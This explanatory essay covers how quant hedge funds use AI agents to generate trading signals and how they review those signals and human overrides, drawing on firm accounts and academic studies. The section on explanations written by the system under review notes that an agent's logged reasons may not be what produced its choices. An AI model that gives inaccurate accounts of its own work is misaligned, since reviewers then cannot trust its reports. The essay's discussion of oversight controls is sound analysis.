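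A reason is also useful after approval, because it gives reviewers something to check when the model loses money. But people can nearly always find a reason. Gloomy weather might make Paris traders pessimistic, but if French shares had risen on cloudy days, someone could have explained that too. Lueck's rule helps only if the reason implies a prediction that could turn out false. If traders' mood explains the effect, it should be weaker in shares that trade mostly in London, and a reviewer can test that on data the researcher hasn't used.

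Leda Braga, chief executive of the quant firm Systematica Investments, argued for combining machine learning with human skill rather than aiming for autonomous investing. Risk.net's *Man and machine need each other* quotes her reason: "the errors made by humans and robots are different". Suppose automatic tests miss 20% of bad models and a human reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of bad models pass both. But if the tests wrongly reject 10% of good models and the reviewer rejects 20%, the fund loses 28% of its good models. Requiring models to pass both checks is worthwhile when bad models are common or expensive, but less so for a firm short of good ideas.

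### What AI agents do at the large funds

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and code. Man Group has published the most detail about using agents to develop trading models, though its accounts come from people with a product to promote.

Man Numeric's system, AlphaGPT, uses three kinds of agent: one proposes ideas, another writes the code, and a third checks the results for statistical significance, risk and economic sense, according to AI Street's November 2025 newsletter, which summarizes Man's own paper. The system writes its hypothesis in English before it writes any code. Fang said that neither people nor agents may reverse a signal after seeing the results. If AlphaGPT predicts that shares of companies with rising card sales will go up, and the test shows them going down, it can't switch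 to betting that they will fall.

AlphaGPT can do all of this before anyone looks at its work. A human investment committee then has to approve the signal before it can be traded, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. The reviewers can see the hypothesis, the test results, the code and a log of the agent's stated reasons for each choice. Fang said people review every step and developers inspect the code line by line.

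AHL's separate tools include Alpha Assistant, which helps researchers write code and run analyses on request (GSFM, *A Trend Following Deep Dive*, 2025). Another, AlphaTrend, follows a fixed sequence of steps to propose, code and study trend-following signals (GSFM, *A Trend Following Deep Dive*, 2026). A fixed sequence makes proposals easier to review because they have all gone through the same tests, but it may miss a problem that its designers didn't think of.

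It is unclear how many of the agents' ideas are used to trade real money. Fang said in July 2025 that several dozen signals had been approved for live trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. A year later Collier put the number at 15 or 20 models. One model can contain several signals, so both could be right, but the firm may also have withdrawn some signals or counted them differently. Neither man said how many proposals the committee rejected, which would be more useful for judging its review.

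Man's staff also differ in how much they emphasize human involvement. Fang described people checking every step. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, told the podcast that he wants to hire people who will automate a whole process and are happy not to be "in the loop". He was speaking about the whole firm, so he wasn't directly contradicting Fang. But line-by-line inspection is slow, and the firm's use of language models, measured by the amount of text processed, had grown 86-fold since January.

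Bridgewater gives AI a larger role in one of its strategies. *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* states that the firm's "artificial investment associate" generates the investment logic, and that the firm will use AI tools directly for investment decisions once it has determined that the use and oversight are consistent with its obligations. Bridgewater therefore seems to approve the system rather than each trade. According to The Wealth Advisor, when the fund opened, people were to help with risk management, data and execution, and they could use a manual kill switch. McCombs School of Business, however, describes dashboards that require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade, though these may belong to another part of Bridgewater, where AI assists human investors.

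According to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, the firm's AI systems manage billions of dollars and lay out their reasoning in a form people can question. The firm considers this useful for finding errors and reassuring clients. Bridgewater's chief executive said in 2025 that the AI fund's returns were uncorrelated with those of its human investors. This appeals to clients, but it makes review harder because the firm's experienced investors can't treat disagreement with their own views as a sign of a mistake.

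Some investment teams at Citadel, another large hedge fund firm, have built AI versions of themselves that can conduct research independently. The firm encourages its fundamental teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form investment theses independently. Strict controls are meant to confine the agents to designated environments, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (2026). These limits govern where an agent may operate and what it is for, but do not show who approves a resulting trade or what that person sees. At the same conference, a Bridgewater partner called the security and operational risks of autonomous agents an unresolved challenge.

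According to the McCombs commentary, a secondhand account, individual desks at D. E. Shaw build their own AI tools, while a central team logs the prompts and enforces rules on which models the desks may use. A prompt log lets someone reconstruct what an employee asked for, but it is weaker evidence of how the firm reviews the answer. The most detailed public evidence on approval at Two Sigma is still the case of the altered parameters, in which the SEC blamed a person rather than an AI agent.

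### Ideas that pass by chance

If researchers test 1,000 worthless ideas at the 5% significance level, about 50 will pass. Antoine Forterre, Man Group's finance and operations chief, said the firm's agents sift through 40 years of data for predictors of performance, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Even over 40 years, the best of 1,000 unrelated, worthless ideas would show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, which would be respectable for a trend follower.

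Man says that AlphaGPT's signals pass the same thresholds as human research. Those thresholds aren't strict enough if the agents test far more ideas. A team that tests 20 worthless ideas a year will get about one past the 5% threshold, while a system that tests 1,000 will get about 50 past it. To keep the chance of even one false pass near 5%, the system would need a threshold of 0.005% for each idea. A real strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would then need about 15 years of data to have an even chance of passing, compared with less than three years at the 5% level.

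A second test on unseen data is usually better. It would cut the 50 false passes to two or three, provided the agents can't see the result and try again.

Naming an idea in advance also protects against this kind of luck. *Alpha-GPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that an academic system of the same name, unrelated to Man's, ranked in the top ten of more than 41,000 teams in a 2024 quant contest. Some team has to win even if none has any skill, but the chance that one particular team would finish in the top ten by luck is about one in 4,100. So the result is good evidence of ability at the contest's task, unless the researchers entered many versions and reported the best.

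Practitioners report disappointing results, as one would expect from these numbers. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London quant firm, told Hedgeweek in November 2026 that signals developed with AI often improve a strategy greatly in simulations but add much less in live trading, even when researchers correct for the number of tests. According to the CFA Institute, the consulting firm Mercer found that 55% of asset managers use AI somewhere in the investment process but only 8% report a measurable improvement in returns. Because returns are so noisy, some of the other managers may have had gains too small to measure.

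### Explanations written by the system under review

A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any pattern. Novy-Marx and Velikov, two finance professors, had AI generate complete research papers and warned that people could use the method to "industrialize" inventing hypotheses after the results are known. A committee that reads 50 well-argued proposals can't tell from the writing which arguments came before the results.

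Man's rule that the hypothesis comes before the code deals with part of this problem. But AlphaGPT gets ideas from academic papers that report which patterns made money in the past, so a hypothesis written before the fund's own test can still reflect earlier tests on the same years. Again, only data from after both the papers and the model's training text can settle the question.

The agents' logs are useful for finding the step at which an agent picked a dataset or excluded some shares, but they may not give the firm the full transparency that Fang said they do. The same system generates the logs, and the reason an agent records may not be what produced the choice. If an agent writes that it excluded small companies because they are expensive to trade, the reviewer can test this by putting them back with realistic costs. If the profit disappears for some other reason, the stated one was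 wrong or incomplete.

Using a second agent as a critic is of limited help because it can miss the same bad ideas as the first. Brian Kelly, who trades his own money through his one-person firm, Bracket22, has four agents, including one whose only job is to attack investment ideas. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, noted that agents built on similar models and data can share a blind spot even when he keeps them apart. Fang argued that colleagues who work together start to think alike, and that a language model can notice what they miss. Both points favor pairing people with AI over pairing two copies of the same model.

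Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave AI models a research task that 164 human teams had already done, and the spread of the models' results differed from that of the teams' results. A reviewer who runs the same agent ten times can learn how stable its answer is, but not how much ten independent researchers would disagree.

Errors can also compound in long chains of agents. Andrew Ang, who ran factor investing at BlackRock, built a system in which about 50 agents do tasks ranging from economic analysis to estimating correlations, according to *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*. If each of 50 agents were independently right 99% of the time and the answer depended on all of them, the answer would be right only about 61% of the time. A person who sees only the final portfolio would have to work backward to find the mistake.

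### Too many proposals and approval by habit

AlphaGPT can produce a viable research concept in minutes rather than days. A system that finished one every ten minutes would produce about 1,000 a week. If 50 of them passed the automatic tests and each needed ten hours of careful review, the firm would need more than 12 full-time reviewers. With only four, it could spend about three hours on each concept. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a similar bottleneck in science, where agents can propose ideas faster than people can validate them.

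Kinlay estimates that diagnostic tests take about 20% of a researcher's time and final judgment 10%. He thinks agents are much better than people working alone at most of the rest, but worst at judging whether a result is real. If an idea used to take 100 hours and agents make the other 70 hours of work ten times faster, it now takes 37 hours, of which 30 are testing and judgment. To get ten times as many ideas from the same staff, a firm would have to cut testing and judgment.

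Limiting the number of proposals would be better. A firm could, for example, let each research group submit only five a month, so that the group has to choose its best ideas. It could also require a new signal to improve the existing book by a minimum amount, which would remove most copies of familiar patterns before a person sees them.

Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, has warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees depend too heavily on what AI produces. Reviewers who approve models are especially prone to this because they get so little feedback, and each approval that causes no visible trouble makes the next one easier. It can take more than a decade to distinguish a worthless model from an unlucky one, so for years a committee that approves everything will look about as competent as one that reads carefully.

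A firm can get faster feedback on its review process by secretly planting faulty proposals among the real ones. Some might contain a date error that lets the model use tomorrow's prices, while others could be disguised copies of models the fund already runs. If the committee approves 12 of 20 planted proposals, the firm learns within months that its review catches fewer than half. The planted models must never reach live trading, so someone outside the committee has to keep a list of them.

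## Measuring whether overrides help

A firm has to evaluate the people who override its models by the overrides they have actually made. It can test the committee that approves its models by planting faulty ones, but it can't create a market crisis to test the people who make overrides. It needs to score each override and have enough of them to separate judgment from luck.

### Scoring one override

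The score compares the fund with its shadow portfolio over a period chosen in advance:

value of the override = fund's profit − shadow portfolio's profit

An override's value is the fund's profit minus the profit of a shadow portfolio that follows the model without overrides, both after trading costs. Suppose a fund with $100 million in capital holds $25 million of copper, as its model recommends, and a committee halves the position for ten trading days. Copper falls 4%, so the shadow portfolio loses $1 million and the fund loses $500,000. Selling $12.5 million of copper and buying it back costs 0.1% each way, or $25,000 in total, so the override adds $475,000, or 0.475% of capital. If copper had risen 4%, the override would have cost the fund $525,000.

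The shadow portfolio has to keep following the model during those ten days. If copper becomes more volatile on the third day and the program would have cut the position to $15 million, the shadow portfolio holds $15 million from then on. If it kept the original position instead, the committee would get credit for a cut that volatility scaling would have made anyway.

Whether an override looks good or bad can depend on the end date used to measure it. In Khandani and Lo's simulation of August 2007, a manager who halved the book on Wednesday evening would have been ahead of the shadow portfolio by 5.7% of starting capital at Thursday's close, but behind by 6.1% at Friday's. The firm should score each override on an end date recorded when the override began, so that no one can pick the date afterward to defend or condemn the decision. It should treat any extension as a new override with its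 own score.

Overlapping overrides need a joint score, because adding their separate scores can count the same avoided loss twice. For example, one person might block a $25 million copper position while a committee halves the whole book. If copper then falls 4%, the block alone would have saved $1 million on copper and the cut alone $500,000, but together they save only $1 million.

### How many overrides it takes

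Suppose overrides add 0.1% of capital on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. After n independent overrides, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√n percent. The average is two standard errors above zero when

n = (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 100

A firm that makes four overrides a year needs 25 years to collect 100 overrides. The table shows how the number of years needed depends on the size of the benefit.

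| Average value of an override | Overrides needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of capital | 400 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 |

If overrides truly add an average of 0.1% of capital each, 100 of them give a 50% chance of passing the test, and an 80% chance takes about 200. Four such overrides a year would add 0.4% of capital, which is well worth having for a fund that expects to earn 10%, but reaching 200 would take about 50 years.

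Counting every blocked trade separately overstates the amount of evidence. If a committee blocks trades in ten airline stocks on the same morning for the same reason, and the results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the ten blocks provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)).

A firm can learn somewhat faster by scoring the override requests it rejected as well as those it approved. Rejected requests are just as easy to score, because market prices are known whether or not the fund made the trade. A firm that approves four of twelve requests a year would have 100 scores in about eight years if it scored all twelve. But those scores measure the judgment of the people who request overrides. To judge the committee that rules on the requests, the firm has to compare the approved requests with the rejected ones, which takes longer.

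A fund can also check the reasons managers give for overrides. A statement such as "The exchange will close within five days" can be marked true or false, which is a much less noisy measure than profit. If such statements are right 70% of the time, about 25 of them are enough to distinguish the record from coin-flipping at two standard errors. But an override made for a correct reason can still lose money if the market price already reflected that reason.

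### What the shadow portfolio leaves out

A simple shadow portfolio keeps the model's positions whatever happens, as if the fund's lenders would never interfere. In the August 2007 example, a leveraged fund had to choose between holding and halving its book after a first loss. A second loss and then an 8% rebound followed. This table gives the value of halving as a percentage of the fund's original capital.

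| Second loss | Score if the shadow portfolio ignores lenders | Score if lenders can force it to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −15 | −8.6 |
| 9% | +3 | +38.2 |

If the two cases are equally likely, halving scores an average of −6 under the simple method and +14.8 under the method that includes the lenders. A firm using the simple method could therefore decide against cuts it needs to survive. Programming the margin rules into the shadow portfolio corrects this. It is harder to allow for lenders that change their rules in a crisis, or for investors who would have withdrawn their money after a larger loss.

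The fund's own trades also distort the comparison. Suppose it sells half of a $600 million book, and the selling steadily pushes prices down by 0.5%. At the new prices, the shadow portfolio has lost $3 million. The fund has lost $2.25 million: $1.5 million on the half it kept and $750,000 on the half it sold. The override appears to have gained $750,000, although it caused the entire loss. If prices recover within a week and the firm calculates the score after that, it gets a loss of $750,000, which is correct. The end date should therefore fall some time after the fund's last large trade.

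A blocked purchase creates the opposite problem. The shadow portfolio buys at a market price that the fund's real order would have pushed up, so the model looks better than it would have in practice. The fund can correct for this using its records of what similar orders cost.

### Hindsight and selected stories

Firms seldom publish scores for all their overrides, and a few success stories are poor evidence that overrides help. Suppose a firm makes 20 overrides that add nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of capital. The best three would average a gain of about 0.73% by luck. An executive who tells a journalist about only those three can be truthful and still give the impression of great skill. Critics can mislead in the same way by citing only the worst three.

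The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres recommended a log of this kind in his book *Super Crunchers*. Greenbackd, an investment blog, quotes his advice to keep track of how experts fare when they "wave off the suggestions of the formulas". Ayres also illustrated the danger of discretion with the Mercury astronauts, who insisted on a hatch they could open themselves. In his account, Gus Grissom panicked after splashdown in 1961 and blew the hatch too early, sinking the capsule. Grissom always maintained that the hatch had blown by itself, so the story is a weaker argument than a log.

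Knowing the result also changes how people rate a decision. A firm can reduce this effect by asking someone who doesn't know what happened to grade the written reasons for the decision, before the scores go to the people who made it.

The record, including interviews, also leaves out funds that failed, whether because somebody overrode the model or because nobody did. In *Hedge Fund Battle*, Rabener and Rogers compared 28 discretionary and 22 systematic market-neutral funds and found similar performance from 2009 to 2020, but the comparison included only funds still operating in 2020. To show how much survivorship bias can matter, they compared an index with a lot of it to one with little. The gap was 4.2% a year, which compounds to about 50% over a decade.

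### Systematic and discretionary funds

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017), the best-known large comparison of systematic and discretionary funds, uses better data. It covers more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014, including ones that had closed, and excludes returns that funds added to the database retrospectively. It classes a fund as systematic if its description contains a word such as "algorithm" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. The sample includes equity funds, which trade shares, and macro funds, which trade whole markets such as currencies and bonds.

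The study then removed the part of each group's return that came from well-known risks, such as owning shares and bonds. The last column shows the remaining return divided by its volatility.

| Type of fund | Yearly return above cash | After removing known risks | Return per unit of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 0.31 |
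| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 0.25 |

The systematic macro funds' lead of 3.28 percentage points a year is only 1.66 standard errors from zero. It would take about 27 years of data for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors. The difference between the equity groups is close to zero.

Part of systematic macro funds' lead over discretionary ones also depends on how the study treats volatility. Macro funds tended to do well when share prices swung widely, much like a strategy of buying options every month, which works like insurance and loses money on average. Harvey and colleagues credited systematic macro funds with 3.21 points a year for this protection and discretionary ones with 1.28, which accounts for 1.93 points of the gap. They did not count trend following in futures as a known risk, because academics documented it only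 after 1996. That reason is fair, but the choice favors funds like AHL's. Rattray and Van Hemert worked for Man Group, Harvey advised it, and the fourth author, Andrew Sinclair, had recently left the firm.

The study is decent evidence against the belief that systematic funds are generally worse, but it doesn't measure overrides. A fund with "model" in its description counts as systematic even if its managers overrule the model every week. Measuring the effect of an override means comparing one fund's results with and without it, but the study compares two groups of funds that trade different things with different amounts of risk. The choice of manager also mattered more than the label. Within each type, a fund at the 75th percentile earned between 5.5 and 7.7 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th.

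### Why people abandon a better formula

Psychology has much more evidence than finance on how people compare with formulas. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed 20 studies in which formulas did better than human judges. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behavior, which found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Most of these studies compare a person's judgment with a formula's. Overriding is a different task, because the person sees the formula's answer first and needs to improve on it only occasionally.

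Dietvorst and colleagues studied why people reject formulas that predict better than they do. In their first experiment, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's next ten predictions or their own. In all five experiments, people's errors were larger than the model's, by 15% to 97% depending on the task.

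People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw predictions from both the model and a person (themselves or someone else), 83% saw the model predict more accurately, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make errors lowered their confidence in it, while seeing a person make larger errors mostly left their confidence in the person unchanged.

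*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to contradict Dietvorst's result. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model if they had not yet seen it perform. Quant fund staff are less well placed to trust their model, because if it is wrong on 49% of its trades, they see its mistakes every day.

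Quants who have spent a career with models may be less easily discouraged than students playing for $10. But expertise alone may not prevent discouragement, since Dietvorst and his coauthors cite older work in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on the formula and did worse.

People also bring their own habits to the trades they take over. Liaudinskas found in *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading* that human traders on the Copenhagen stock exchange sold their winning positions faster than their losing ones, while algorithms as a group showed no significant tendency to do so. The difference grew on colder mornings, which suggests a psychological cause. A firm can look for this habit in its log by comparing how often overrides close winning positions with how often they close losing ones.

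### Letting people adjust the model a little

Letting people make small changes to a model's predictions may keep them from abandoning it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a math test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

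The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make hardly affected whether they accepted a model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% accepted a model they couldn't change, 71% accepted one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% accepted one they could adjust by only 2. Those allowed to adjust made more accurate predictions because more of them used the model, not because of their adjustments.

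A shadow portfolio can show what small adjustments cost, but not whether they kept a nervous manager from switching the model off. The cost is easy to limit by capping the adjustments. If traders may change any position by up to 10% and their changes are pure noise, the fund's Sharpe ratio falls by about 0.5% of its value. If they cut every position by the full 10%, the fund gives up a tenth of its expected return above cash. A 10% limit is far too small for an emergency, so the firm would still need a separate procedure for large cuts.

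Dietvorst and colleagues report that Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin surveyed 149 professional forecasters and found that many ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight. With two coauthors, they later examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments helped much less than downward ones.

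A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. That fits the broken-leg argument. But a company's planners know about its promotions before anyone else, and a fund rarely has such an advantage over the market.

Overruling a test seems to work badly in hiring. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for service jobs (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). Managers who overruled the test more often than others with similar applicants hired people who left sooner. A fund with several portfolio managers could similarly check whether those who override most have the worst scores. The managers would need similar models, since a manager with a poor model has good reason to override it.

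### Lending and trading studies

Lenders make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can measure effects that no fund could detect. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a shadow portfolio. At a Chinese company lending to small businesses, an AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then talked to the borrower for about half an hour and made the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers in 2024 and compares the profit on each with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned.

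The officers raised profit by an average of 0.209% of the loan amount, with a standard deviation of 6.164%, and made about 43% of the loans less profitable. By the formula used above, detecting an effect that small at two standard errors takes about 3,500 independent loans ((2 × 6.164 ÷ 0.209)²). An officer there approved nearly 800 loans a year and would reach that number in under five years, while a fund making four equally noisy overrides a year would need more than 800 years.

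The gain came mainly from larger loans, so it may not reflect better judgment of borrowers. Officers approved an average of 161,846 yuan where the AI recommended 126,947, and they charged lower interest. Average profit rose from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan per loan, but it fell from about 9.5% to 8.1% of the approved credit. A fund manager could produce a similar result by raising leverage in a good year. The estimate also relies on the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. A fund doesn't need such an assumption for a small position, because the market price would have been the same with or without the override.

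Chen and colleagues also found that officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during busy hours. The smallest of the effects linked to ties and incentives was about 0.6% of the loan, nearly three times the average gain. A fund's log could record similar things, including whether the person making the override had been working through the night, as Brown had in March 2000.

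Randomized experiments give stronger evidence of causation. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sell to business customers on credit and rely on machine-generated credit scores. A random half received a slider that let them adjust the recommended credit limit. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved relative to those of the other half's customers, but credit risk improved only among private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where lenders competed for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk and more sales. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

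If people help only where the model has almost no data, a fund trading copper futures or large companies' shares should expect little benefit from overrides on an ordinary day. Overrides are more likely to help with an obscure bond or a market that may be about to close.

Seeing the reasons behind a recommendation can help people decide when to disagree with it. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with loan evaluators who used an accurate algorithm. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a small set of cases in which the algorithm's stated factors seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators who could see those factors did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. Excessive disagreement made decisions worse. A fund could show its traders the main inputs behind a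 position, though this would help little with a model that combines thousands of weak patterns.

Other results vary with the task. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on car loans in which automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. This experiment, too, compared people with machines rather than testing overrides. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes an experiment at a large European savings bank in which giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. In any large group some people will do so by luck, and a firm that promotes its most successful overrider may be mistaking luck for skill.

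Direct evidence from trading is scarce. Carlo Zarattini and Marios Stamatoudis took 9,794 cases between 2016 and 2023 in which a US share opened more than 6% above its previous close. An experienced trader picked 1,580 of them and managed each trade. The resulting portfolio grew by 59.1% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.70 and a maximum drawdown of 35%, while six automatic rules did poorly, according to LeCompte, in *The Value of an Experienced Technician?*

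Quantpedia's *Combining Discretionary and Algorithmic Trading* covers one trader and a hypothetical portfolio. It describes the design as preventing the trader from using later information, but someone who traded through those years might still recognize a famous price jump. Beating six bad rules is also much easier than improving a model that already works. Still, the result shows that judgment can be tested on thousands of past trades instead of four overrides a year. A fund could give its own staff old cases with the names and dates removed, and score the trades they would have blocked.

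### When one override prevents ruin

A lender with 18,490 small loans can judge its officers by their average results because no single loan can ruin it. A leveraged fund has one portfolio and can lose nearly everything in a week, so the average result of its past overrides may not include the kind of override that decides whether it survives.

Suppose each override has a 95% chance of costing 0.1% of capital and a 5% chance of saving 4%. Overrides then gain about 0.1% on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 20 all lose money. Detecting the benefit at two standard errors takes about 290 overrides, nearly three times as many as in the earlier example with the same average.

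Ruin is so rare that a fund's own record can make a worthwhile safeguard look wasteful. Suppose a fund that always follows its model has a 2% chance each year of losing everything, and a policy of cutting risk in emergencies lowers this to 1% but costs 0.5% of capital a year. The policy saves an average of 1% of capital a year, twice what it costs. Even without it, though, the fund would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of surviving 20 years. In that case, the firm would have logged costs of about 10% of capital and no disaster avoided, and a manager reading the log would probably abolish the policy.

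The same argument can excuse almost any override, since the person responsible can always say it might have saved the fund. A firm can guard against this by treating emergency cuts as insurance with a yearly budget, for example 0.5% of capital, to cover trading costs and the expected return given up. It should estimate the chance of ruin with stress tests that include its lenders' margin rules, because it can't estimate that chance from its own history. It should also compare the policy with other uses of the money. For a fund that expects to earn 10% a year above cash, running the whole book 5% smaller all year would also cost 0.5%. If stress tests show that the smaller book lowers the chance of ruin as much as emergency cuts do, the fund can have the same protection without relying on anyone's judgment in an emergency.
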